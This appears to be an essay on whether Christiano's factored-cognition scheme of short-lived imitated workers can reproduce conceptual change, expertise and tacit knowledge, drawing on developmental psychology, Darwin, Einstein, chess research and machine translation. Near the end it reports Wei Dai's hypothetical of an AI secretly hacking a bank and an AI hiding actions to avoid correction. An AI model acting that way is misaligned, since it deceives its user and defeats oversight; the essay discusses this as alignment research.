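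Carey describes lessons, designed by the researcher Carol Smith, that take children through this change. Children who think a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why fifty grains move the scale. They then work with drawings of dots in boxes, where the boxes stand for volume and the dots for weight. Twelve dots spread over three boxes make four per box, and twelve spread over six make two, so two objects can have the same weight but different densities. The children gradually separate weight from density by going back and forth between the drawings and real objects.

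These lessons split a conceptual change into short stretches, which is encouraging for Christiano's scheme. But the same child attends every lesson, and each one relies on what the earlier ones changed in her.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept they cannot already express. To learn what a word means, he thought, you have to guess what it applies to and test the guess. Someone learning "red" might guess that it applies to red things and check this against examples. But making that guess requires the concept of red, so the learner either already had the concept or could put it together from others. Fodor at one time concluded that people are born with every concept that a single word expresses, including "electron".

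Carey accepts that learning usually involves testing guesses, but denies that the learner must be able to state the right one at the start. A two-year-old knows where "seven" comes in the counting list long before she can say what it means. The word's place in the list limits what it could mean, and she learns the rest of its meaning by matching the list to sets of objects.

Fodor's defenders can ask how the child could recognise "one more" without already having that idea. Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard raise a similar difficulty in a commentary published with Carey's article. They argue that if the process depends on analogy, it builds new concepts from old ones, which leaves the origin of basic concepts unexplained. Carey replies, in effect, that the content was already there in a different form. A child can match toys to people one by one, and so respects the difference between three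 and four in practice, before she has a symbol for it.

Margolis and Laurence (2011) also reject Fodor's conclusion. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, they agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but they think people can also do so without bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping is itself more than one process.

Fodor's view would be more favorable to factored cognition than it first appears. If workers are born with the basic concepts, someone could in principle write notes that explain any idea in terms they already have. Mathematicians do this when they define the slope of a curve using only subtraction, division and the idea of getting as close as you like. But such a definition may still take more than a day to learn, and Carey's account supports Byrnes's view that people can't use some notes until their own thinking has changed.

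### One large shift or many small ones

Psychologists also disagree about what changes. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) summarises the debate. Carey describes old concepts splitting and merging, as when heaviness splits into weight and density, while Michelene Chi describes a concept moving from one basic category to another. For example, students often think of heat as a substance that objects contain, while physicists treat it as a process by which energy moves. Students who think of heat as a substance will expect it to behave like a liquid, so learning more facts about heat may only confuse them more until they change its category.

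Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks that beginners have many small expectations drawn from experience, rather than a theory that has to be overturned. One such expectation is that being closer to something makes its effect stronger. This works for a campfire, but it leads people to say that summer comes when the earth is nearest the sun. Beginners can keep the expectation as they learn where it applies, one situation at a time, and connect it with others.

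The strongest evidence that a whole group of concepts changes together is Carey's finding that children answer consistently across tasks. A child who knows only "one" and "two" when handing over toys also knows only those two when estimating the number of dots on a card. With fractions, whether a child thinks there are numbers between 0 and 1 predicts whether she thinks repeatedly halving a number will ever reach zero. Children who understand that numbers are infinitely divisible also tend to think matter is too. If each concept changed separately, more children should give a mixture of old and new answers.

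But learning to count also involves small steps. A child learns the first few number words separately over many months, then generalises to the rest. Once the child knows those first words, the last step might take only a moment. So even if a group of concepts has to change together, the change could happen within one episode, provided the worker starts the day with everything it requires. A one-day worker usually can't acquire all of that and make the change in the same day.

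DiSessa's view also supports the case for short episodes less than one might expect. The pieces he describes are habits of mind, such as which idea occurs to someone first when they look at a problem. A worker can leave a note warning the next one not to explain the seasons by distance from the sun, but the note doesn't replace the many small corrections that lead a physicist to think of the earth's tilt without trying. If concepts grow this way, the version of Christiano's plan that retrains the model between rounds has the most to gain.

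### Old ideas that stay

People seem to keep their earlier ideas even after they learn the science. In 2012, Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as quickly as they could, as Scientific American reports. The everyday and scientific views agreed on some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The students were slower and less accurate when the views disagreed, whereas both kinds of statement should have been equally easy if they had replaced their old ideas. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge acts to "mask, rather than replace" earlier intuitions.

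*Ghosts of Theories Past* describes an earlier version of the experiment with 65 students. Averaged over ten subject areas, the students got 84 per cent of the statements right when the two views agreed and 63 per cent when they didn't. For statements about heat, the average response time rose from 3.6 seconds to 4.2.

Some of these students had probably never understood the science. They got only 47 per cent of the conflicting statements about evolution right, slightly worse than guessing. But in nine of the ten subjects, they were also slower on conflicting statements when they answered correctly. The difference doesn't seem to come only from comparing simple statements with obscure ones, because Shtulman and Young describe the same effect in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* for pairs as similar as "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight". Earlier research had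 found the effect even in biology professors at Yale, who were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals as living things.

If the old concept survives, learning a new one doesn't require erasing it. This removes one reason to doubt that a series of small updates could produce conceptual change, but it doesn't explain how people acquire the new concept. The old concept's survival also suggests a risk in very short episodes, because a worker who has to answer in a hurry is more likely to fall back on it. A relay of such workers could lose a new concept that each of them would have used correctly with another hour to think.

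### Darwin's notebooks

Children learn from teachers who already have the concept. People who reached a concept first are a closer match to the mathematician with an open problem. Carey thinks that scientists bootstrap too, but must invent the placeholders themselves, and she counts Darwin among those who took years to do it.

Darwin recorded much of his thinking in notebooks as he went along. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied them and found that Darwin's ideas developed gradually, with false starts that included an abandoned theory about simple living particles called monads. Darwin also returned several times to the image of a branching tree. A review of Gruber's book, *Howard E. Gruber, Darwin on man*, emphasises Darwin's ability to keep many ideas separate in his mind but all ready to compare.

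The best-known step came in the autumn of 1838, when Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Malthus argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Darwin already knew that individuals of a species vary and that breeders change animals by choosing which ones to breed. He now saw that if many individuals die young, those with useful differences will survive more often and pass those differences on.

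Darwin wrote this step down in his notebook, but the entry was missing for a long time. He had cut out pages to use in his later work, including the entry on Malthus. De Beer (1960) edited the notebook without those pages in *Darwin's Notebooks on Transmutation of Species*, and thought Darwin had read Malthus no earlier than 3 October, after the notebook was full. The missing entry dates from the last days of September.

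East, discussing how new ideas arise, cites the observation that many people had read Malthus but only Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection that way. This is weak evidence about whether a newcomer with Darwin's notebook and a copy of Malthus would have seen the connection, since most of Malthus's readers weren't trying to explain where species come from. Wallace was, and he succeeded without Darwin's memory or notes, but he had his own long preparation from years of collecting animals in the tropics.

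Natural selection is probably one of the easier great ideas to reach through notes, because it needs no mathematics and a few sentences can explain it to someone who knows about breeding. The biologist Thomas Huxley recalled thinking how stupid he had been not to have thought of it himself. If Darwin had left a one-page summary with the question of what in nature does the selecting that breeders do, a capable person reading Malthus the next day might well have answered it. But Darwin had hundreds of other entries, and he couldn't tell which ones belonged on that page until he knew the answer.

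A large enough team could try every combination of ideas in the notebooks. If there are 200 ideas and each worker spends a day looking for a connection between two of them, checking all 19,900 pairs would take 19,900 days of work, less than 2 per cent of the six-level tree described earlier. But natural selection combines at least three ideas: variation, inheritance and overpopulation. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three ideas out of 200, so spending a day on each would take more days than the whole tree contains, and somebody would then have to recognise the one report that mattered. A person who knows all the ideas may have an advantage because they never need to spend a day on most of these combinations.

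### Einstein's path to general relativity

Christiano guessed that his tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, a theory whose development historians can follow almost page by page. The historian of science John Norton says the search for it lasted from 1907 to 1915, and that the major change came between the summer of 1912 and early 1913, when Einstein connected gravity with curved geometry. A notebook contains his private calculations from those months.

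The central object in the notebook is the metric, a table of numbers that gives the distance between two nearby points from the difference in their coordinates:

$$ds^2 = \sum_{\mu,\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\, dx_\mu\, dx_\nu$$

On a flat sheet of paper, Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two points from the differences in their coordinates. On a globe, the numbers that convert coordinate differences into distances change from place to place, since a degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north. Einstein treated gravity as a variation of this kind in space and time together. He then needed equations for how matter determines those numbers.

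Einstein began almost as a student of the mathematics he needed. On an early page of his notebook, he asks whether a certain quantity is the same in all coordinate systems and works out that it isn't. The mathematics already existed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann found it in the library. A tree of imitated reasoning episodes that started without calculus would have had to invent calculus.

With Grossmann's help, Einstein wrote down a measure of curvature and labelled it the "probable gravitation tensor". Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, explain that it leads to the equations he published on 4 November 1915:

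$$R_{im} = -\kappa T_{im}$$

The left side describes curvature and the right side describes matter. Three weeks later he reached the final form by using a fuller measure of curvature and adding a term on the right:

$$G_{im} = -\kappa\left(T_{im} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{im} T\right)$$

Einstein's notebook contained most of the answer nearly three years early, but he rejected it and in 1913 published different equations that turned out to be wrong.

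Janssen and Renn trace the rejection to a misunderstanding about coordinates. To check a new theory of gravity against Newton's, a physicist picks coordinates that make the comparison easy, as one might choose a map on which a particular route is straight. The choice is only a convenience, and a different problem may need different coordinates. They think Einstein made the choice part of the theory, so the same coordinates had to suit every problem, and these didn't suit a rotating observer. Norton thinks Einstein knew the choice was free but mistakenly treated coordinate systems as more real than they are. The notebook records the calculations and the rejection, yet experts who know the final theory still disagree about what Einstein understood.

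They have had trouble understanding even individual calculations. On one page Einstein shows that an object sliding freely on a curved surface follows the shortest path, which is close to the central idea of his theory. Norton says the calculation's purpose is easy to see once somebody points it out but "virtually impossible" to see before then. Einstein was writing only for himself, and notes written for a successor would have been clearer.

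The step that led Einstein back to the right equations in October 1915 is less well documented. He had defined the gravitational field as a single rate of change of the metric, and he now redefined it as a combination of three. He later called the old definition "a fateful prejudice". Janssen and Renn (2004) argue in *Untying the Knot* that this one change resolved the other difficulties, because by then he had built a framework connecting the field, the conservation of energy and the choice of coordinates. It also changed how those parts fitted together. He had believed that conservation of energy limited which coordinates the theory could allow, and he came to see that allowing more coordinates guaranteed conservation. This resembles the change that Carey describes, in which related concepts adjust to one another, but it took place within a framework that mostly stayed the same.

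Janssen and Renn admit that there is no conclusive evidence of whether Einstein adopted the new definition before or after he returned to the old equations. His published paper presents a neat mathematical argument, and he later remembered the discovery that way. If their reconstruction is right, a model trained on his papers and recollections would learn a different line of reasoning from the one he followed.

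A newcomer who opened the notebook in 1913 would have found nearly the right equations, followed by pages of work that led Einstein to abandon them. To do better, the newcomer would have had to see that the choice of coordinates did not affect the physics. Today's physicists can't be tested this way because they already know the outcome, but researchers have tried something similar with models, using physics from before Einstein.

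Some of Einstein's contemporaries had a chance to continue his work. Michele Besso, a friend, saw that the 1913 equations failed for rotation two years before Einstein admitted it. The mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita disputed parts of the theory in early 1915 after reading a published article about it. Both found faults in Einstein's work that he was slow to accept, and someone new to a problem can help in this way.

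The mathematician David Hilbert tried to find the theory's equations himself after hearing Einstein lecture on it for a week in the summer of 1915. He presented his version on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. The printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper show that he started from the right measure of curvature. But he had also accepted Einstein's mistaken argument that the equations could not hold in every coordinate system, and he added a restriction to satisfy it. He adopted Einstein's error along with his ideas, despite having nearly five months and some of the best mathematical training in the world.

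## What years of practice change in an expert

Hilbert could start work on general relativity after a week of lectures because he already had about thirty years of mathematics behind him. His starting knowledge, K in the bound U ≤ K + L(T), was very large. Much of what psychologists know about expert knowledge comes from chess, where a single rating scale covers everyone from novices to world champions.

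### What a chess master sees

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but spend less time on bad ones. The world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, the length of one episode in Ought's thought experiment.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a board to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild the position from memory. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

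The master rebuilt some kinds of real positions better than others. He placed 62 per cent of the pieces correctly in the first set, which included some games by weaker players and some positions in the middle of an exchange, and 81 per cent in a second set, which came from master games with no exchange under way. He recognised four of the nine games in the second set, but rebuilt those positions hardly any better than the rest.

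Chase and Simon concluded that the master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. The players put pieces back in quick bursts, less than two seconds apart, and paused between bursts. Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk. They proposed that short-term memory has room for about five chunks and holds only a label for each, while the full pattern stays in long-term memory. For a beginner, nearly every piece is a separate chunk, so short-term memory holds only about five pieces. Five chunks of three pieces each would account for most of the master's 16.

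Later researchers had to revise the theory. Chase and Simon tested only three players, and other experiments showed that strong players have some advantage even on random boards. Strong players can also recall more from several boards shown in a row than five small chunks could hold. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) proposed that some chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots that the player can fill quickly. For example, a template for a certain pawn structure might include each side's goals, with slots for the pieces whose places vary between games. According to *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, templates also help players look ahead by letting them think in terms of kinds of position as well as single moves.

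According to the Psychonomic Society, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that experts use not only familiar patterns but also strategic knowledge, which can apply to two boards that look nothing alike. A worker could probably put more of this knowledge than of the patterns into notes, since one sentence about strategy may cover many positions.

### How long it takes

The psychologist John Hayes examined more than 500 notable works by 76 composers and found that only three were written before the tenth year of the composer's career, all in the eighth or ninth year. Some of these composers began as small children, however, so their first ten years also included growing up.

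Simon and Chase similarly estimated that chess players need about ten years to become grandmasters and between 10,000 and 50,000 hours to become masters. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, checked this with a survey of 104 Argentinian players. The 34 masters with available figures had taken 11,053 hours on average, with a range of 3,016 to 23,608. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Magnus Carlsen hardly played until he was eight and became a grandmaster at 13, so ten years isn't a fixed minimum either.

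Psychologists often estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Someone who learned them at a steady rate over 11,053 hours would learn between four and five an hour, or about 36 in an eight-hour day. On this rough estimate, a day's learning adds less than 0.1% to what a master already knows.

Learning is not really so even. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. The number of pieces they recalled grew roughly as a power function of practice,

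$$y = a\,n^b$$

where y is recall, n is the amount of practice, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.3, doubling a player's recall would take ten times as much practice. A one-day worker therefore gets the quickest gains, but the last improvements that separate a master from a good amateur would take far longer than a day.

### What practice explains

The best-known study of practice compared thirty violin students in Berlin. In 1993, Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported that by age 20 the best students had practised alone for an average of more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800, and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers argued that differences in practice largely explain differences in performance, even among experts.

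Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group each student belonged to. The average hours of solo practice by age 18 were:

| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

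In Cleveland, the best students had practised no more than the good ones, though both groups had practised much more than the third group. Both studies were small and relied on people's memories of their childhood practice.

Macnamara et al. (2014) pooled 88 studies covering about 11,000 people. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives corrected figures, all within about two percentage points of the originals. In the corrected figures, practice explained 14 per cent of the variation in performance between people overall, with 24 per cent in games, 23 in music, 20 in sports, 5 in education and 1 in professions. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) objected in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that many of the studies counted competitions and general experience as practice. Using only studies that met their stricter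 criteria, they put the share at 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after correcting for measurement error.

None of these percentages measures how much of an expert's skill came from practice. If two players start with the same rating, and one gains 200 points per thousand hours and practises for 3,000 hours while the other gains 50 and practises for 12,000, both improve by 600 points. The difference in their hours explains no difference in their final ratings, yet neither would have improved without practice. Hambrick and colleagues make this distinction and accept that experts need training. Even the fastest master in the chess survey needed the equivalent of 377 eight-hour days of practice.

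Chess and the violin may be poor guides to research, though. Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 24 per cent of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4 per cent in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Familiar patterns help most when they recur, and a scientist with a new problem may meet fewer of them than a chess player does. The figure for professions is weak evidence either way, because it comes from only seven results.

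### Slow and broad beginnings

More recent work casts doubt on whether the best performers specialise early. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including athletes, scientists, composers and chess players. The very best adults had usually progressed more slowly early on than those who ended up just below them, and had practised a wider range of activities. At their peak, chess players ranked in the world's top three were rated 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. Famous opera composers tended to write more successful operas if they had experience in many genres, and less successful ones if they had written more operas of the same kind.

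Critics suspect that the way researchers choose their subjects produces at least some of this pattern. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the population and still appear negatively correlated among the elite. Suppose scientists can make a list of top performers through either early fame or great later work. Those on the list who had no early fame must have done great later work, so early fame will look like a disadvantage within the list even if it usually helps. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* applies the same concern to expertise research more widely.

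Güllich and colleagues say that related statistical objections can't explain why the relationship reverses, but Nivard argues that selection can reverse it. Güllich and colleagues also report in their own review that athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones. In *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*, Rutgers accepts that late developers are common at the top but warns against concluding that early success does harm.

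Güllich and colleagues suggest that breadth, if it does help, may do so because people who try several fields find one that suits them, avoid burning out, or become better at learning. A system of imitated workers could get the first benefit by recording people who have already found the right field, and its workers don't burn out. The third benefit is harder to copy. A language model has read about almost every subject, but Byrnes doubts that imitation can give it a person's growing ability to learn.

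### Inherited expertise and new expertise

A model can learn to imitate a chess master without repeating the master's 11,000 hours of practice. The master's chunks affect which moves he considers, so a model trained on enough of his games can learn to choose similar moves, even if it represents the board differently. Christiano's scheme can therefore capture some of the expertise the master developed before the recordings.

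New expertise is the skill people would develop in a subject created while the system is running. If a team invents a new branch of mathematics, its members will gradually learn to recognise its common situations and which moves tend to work in them. A one-day worker starts without knowing these patterns, however good the mathematicians in the original recordings were.

Chase and Simon's random boards are an extreme case of an expert's patterns no longer fitting. Real subjects rarely change so completely. Hilbert's knowledge, for instance, was still very useful in general relativity. An expert in one field probably starts a neighbouring field well above a beginner but well below the people who later learn it as their first field.

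Notes could supply some of the missing patterns. Suppose the workers must master a newly invented board game that also has 50,000 important patterns. Reading a list of them at ten seconds each would take 139 hours, but 18 workers could each read about 2,800 of them in a day and have a quarter of an hour left to look for them on the board. Another worker would then combine the 18 reports.

This would make up for much of what each worker lacks, but somebody has to find the patterns first. Human players form them over thousands of hours, mostly without writing them down. The worker who combines the reports also gets 18 lists of features, whereas a master sees one position and a few promising moves. If the best move depends on how several patterns interact, the workers may need many more rounds of questions to find it.

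### The burden of knowledge

The size of this loss depends on how much people must learn about a new subject before they can contribute to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls the growth in this required learning the "burden of knowledge". Studying Nobel laureates and great inventors, he found that innovators at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its beginning. He also found that inventors increasingly specialised and worked in teams.

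Eight extra years of preparation per century is about 20 extra working days for each year of progress. At that rate, less than three weeks of progress would add a full day of study, so a worker who had only one day would have no time left for new work. Ten years of progress would add about 200 days. Christiano hopes to match 1,000 competent people working for ten years, which is roughly ten years of progress in a specialised field, since 1,000 people may be most of its researchers.

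Degrees may have become longer and careers slower for reasons other than the amount people have to learn, so these numbers could overstate the burden. They could also understate it, because people also cope by specialising more narrowly, and the delay in their careers doesn't reflect all the knowledge their field has gained.

Specialisation and teamwork partly support Christiano's view, because they show that science can keep advancing after its subject has become too large for one person to master. A tree of workers could divide knowledge even more finely. But human specialists still spend years preparing for their narrower fields, and they remember what they learned when they meet a colleague from another field.

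### Whether a faster learner needs the years

A defender of short episodes can reply that people take years because they read slowly, forget much of what they read and have to sleep. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 11,053 hours would read about 166 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. AlphaZero became expert at chess within hours by playing millions of games against itself. So expertise does not require ten calendar years.

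AlphaZero's millions of games were still a long development. Practice also involves more than taking in information. In Ericsson and Harwell's account, a music student imagines the sound they want, plays, listens for the difference and tries again. Lessons with a teacher refine the student's idea of the sound, so they can hear mistakes they had missed. Each attempt therefore depends on how earlier ones changed the student, so a faster learner could complete this cycle sooner but couldn't make all the attempts at once.

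To fit the practice of the fastest player to reach chess master into one eight-hour day, a model would have to learn 377 times as fast. Models already read far more than 377 times as fast as people, but it is less certain that reading notes on a new subject can replace practising it. If each worker could become expert from the notes within minutes, forgetting everything at the end of the day would matter little. Otherwise, the system would have to store new expertise in its weights or keep paying for many less expert workers to compensate.

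## Knowledge that people use but cannot state

Chess masters can't list most of the patterns that guide their moves. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, you can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find them. Notes leave out whatever their writer can't put into words, so a series of short-lived workers who pass on what they know through notes may lose some of the knowledge that each of them used.

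Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright again. To balance a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve needs a radius of about

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, a lean of 5 degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius has to be about 7 metres. Cyclists roughly follow this rule, though hardly any of them know it. Learning it wouldn't help a beginner much, because nobody can measure the angle and do the calculation before hitting the ground.

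Polanyi also described a machine he had seen in Hungary for blowing light bulbs. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one ran for a year without producing a single flawless bulb. The factory had bought the machine without acquiring the skill needed to run it.

### The laboratories that copied a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar gap between instructions and skill in physics. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and articles describing it soon followed.

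Collins found that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who knew the design but had never made it work was not enough. Even scientists who learned from a successful builder usually needed a long period of visits and telephone calls, and some still failed.

The written instructions left out the length of one wire. The laser works only if a large electric charge crosses the gas quickly and evenly, and a long wire between the electrode and the capacitor that stores the charge slows the charge down. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wire should be. At first, even scientists with working lasers didn't know that the length mattered. A visitor who copied their layout would get a short wire without realising its importance, while someone working from the diagram might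 put the capacitor wherever it fitted and get only sparks.

Scientists deliberately withheld some information because their laboratories were competitors. One told Collins that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Personal contact helped with this too, since a visitor could look around and ask about things nobody had volunteered.

Collins later described a more extreme case. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing, and for about twenty years Western laboratories couldn't match their result. The measurement depended partly on putting the right trace of grease on the thread that held the crystal. One of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. Western physicists repeated the measurement only after the two groups had spent time in each other's laboratories.

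These few cases come from the edge of what was possible at the time, where knowledge is hardest to write down. Manufacturers later sold TEA lasers, so drawings and parts lists must eventually have included much of what the first builders learned in person.

### What someone could write down

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it. He called it relational when someone could write it down but hasn't. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the reader lacks it or that they rely on it themselves. The length of the laser's wire was relational knowledge, and once somebody had worked it out, they could pass it on in a single sentence.

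Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body and brain. Scientists can in principle write down how it works, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles, but a person who reads the description still has to practise.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling through traffic requires a sense of when drivers will give way, which differs from city to city and changes over the years. Speaking a language well requires a similar sense of what people will find funny or rude. Collins thought that nobody knows how to write this knowledge down, and that people acquire it only by taking part in the community's life.

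Relational knowledge is the easiest of these for Christiano's scheme to handle. Workers who can exchange messages can ask about a missing detail, much as the laser builders did by telephone. Software could also restore a model worker to its state at the end of an earlier episode so that a later worker could question it, whereas a human laboratory can't restore what a colleague has forgotten. But a worker still has to notice that something is missing, and the laser builders often didn't know what to ask.

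Workers don't need notes for somatic and collective knowledge that they already have. A model trained on recordings of mathematicians may pick up their feel for a promising proof, just as one trained on recordings of cyclists might pick up their balance. In the bound U ≤ K + L(T), this knowledge is part of K. But workers can use it only on tasks that call for it, and a task may no longer call for it after being split into pieces.

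### Translating a sentence in pieces

Christiano raised this problem himself, using translation as his example. The computer scientist Wei Dai extended the example in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), writing that a bilingual person's knowledge of two languages lies in the connections of their brain, where they can't inspect it. The only way to use that knowledge is to give the person whole sentences in context, the kind of input they learned from.

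In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used a now classic example to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. A boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A French speaker reading this knows at once that the pen is a playpen. But suppose one worker translates "the box", another "was in" and a third "the pen". The third will probably choose the French word for a writing instrument. All three may be excellent translators with clear instructions, but none of them can use what they know in the task they were given.

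The workers could recover from this mistake. One could ask which meanings of "pen" refer to something large enough to hold a box, and another could answer from general knowledge. This works because someone can state the reason for the right choice. But a translator deciding whether a remark between two old friends sounds teasing or cruel may be unable to give a reason, and the answer may depend on ten small features of the conversation at once.

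Dai gives two reasons a system might divide tasks this finely. The task and its background may be too complicated for a person to take in during the time allowed, or the designers may be worried about security. A long, unusual input could mislead a worker or manipulate them into doing harm, and short, familiar questions make this less likely.

### The impoverished overseer

In a passage that Dai quotes, Christiano proposes to keep breaking tasks down even though "we will lose certain abilities". The process would replace the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries.

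With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word sequences and a trillion three-word ones, so a billion queries would cover every pair but only a thousandth of the triples. Some sequences are much more common than others, so the overseer would recognise more real phrases than this suggests, but it still wouldn't recognise most ordinary sentences of 15 or 20 words.

Christiano's remedy is for the system to relearn the lost skill from outside sources. The combined workers could study translated texts and consult human translators. They would store what they found in an internal state as rich as any that ordinary training would have produced, then use it to translate. He conceded that outside sources bring risks, but hoped to have "isolated" these from the problem of training the system.

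Dai worried less about translation than about the system's ability to judge how to help. Christiano wants the assistant to be corrigible, which Dai describes as roughly "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". A considerate assistant comes to understand the person they work for and considers what that person would object to when handling a request. People mostly can't say how they do this. If workers can do it only when they see the whole request, splitting it up could remove the good judgement that the scheme relies on.

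Dai argues that the result would be an overly literal assistant that doesn't notice its own misunderstandings, because sentences are often ambiguous and recognizing the ambiguity takes a good knowledge of the language. Relearning runs into the same difficulty. If the system shows people large pieces of its problem, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers. If it shows them only small pieces, their answers will leave out the knowledge it needs. Dai also asks why anyone would use such a system to relearn the skill when ordinary machine learning could acquire it directly.

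### Christiano's answer

In the comments, Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which a capable system could probably avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought a system could avoid such deliberate betrayal even while it still understood people poorly.

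He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped to find a core that would get better at this as amplification proceeds and never start working against the user. On this view, the early assistant can interpret its user's wishes poorly as long as it asks questions and accepts correction.

Another participant suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time working out how to spot ambiguities, then train the overseer to do it in small steps. Dai answered that this would amount to giving people an algorithm to carry out by hand, and asked why the designers shouldn't just program it. Christiano's main reply was that the algorithm might be hopelessly slow, and that amplification and distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete. He added that people answering even fairly small questions can express much more than a hand-written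 program.

The first of these replies works only if someone can state the skill as an algorithm, however slow. This is plausible for relational knowledge. But linguists and psychologists have tried for decades to explain how a translator knows what sounds right, or how people sense what would upset a particular person, without producing a complete set of rules.

Dai also noted that people keep learning what they and others value, through a process that changes their brains and that nobody fully understands. A substitute might learn more slowly or arrive at different values. Christiano did not claim that his scheme would reproduce this process. He allowed that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress because nobody could automate it, and said he was aiming for an AI that could discuss this risk sensibly and act reasonably given its limits. He conceded a significant point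 about development, but his claims about results remain mostly intact.

Neither Dai nor Christiano thought the exchange had settled the matter. Dai later added a note that he had used "corrigibility" somewhat differently from Christiano. Christiano called the post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

### Whole tasks and split tasks

The argument about translation counts against splitting tasks up but not against imitation, because a model can learn from complete translations without anyone explaining how to translate. If the training examples show that a box can be in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, the model can learn to choose the right word for "pen" without a written rule about the size of pens.

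Machine translation has tested this on a large scale. For decades, programmers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand, with limited success. Later systems learned from human translations instead. Until 2016, Google Translate mainly cut sentences into short phrases, looked up likely translations for each phrase and joined the results. Google then introduced a neural network that read the whole sentence before it began to write. When people compared the two on simple, isolated sentences, the new system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average. This shows how much skill a model can acquire from whole examples without anybody stating it, although the new network was also a better learner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting sentences.

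The same thing happened with longer texts. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news when raters judged one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare entire articles, and they preferred the human versions more strongly than they had for single sentences. Choices that look fine in one sentence, such as how to translate a name or whom "they" refers to, may clash with the next sentence.

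Current language models can take a whole document into account when translating it. By 2024, general-purpose models ranked among the best systems for most language pairs in the main annual translation competition, although the organisers said that translation was not yet solved. Models now routinely translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly.

This success also counts against one part of Collins's view, his doubt that a machine could acquire collective knowledge without taking part in a society. Language models don't live in a society in any ordinary sense, yet they have picked up much of what French speakers find polite or odd. Words may record thought only partially, but billions of sentences evidently preserve much of this knowledge. They preserve less of it for languages with little written text, and none of it for habits that formed after the texts were collected.

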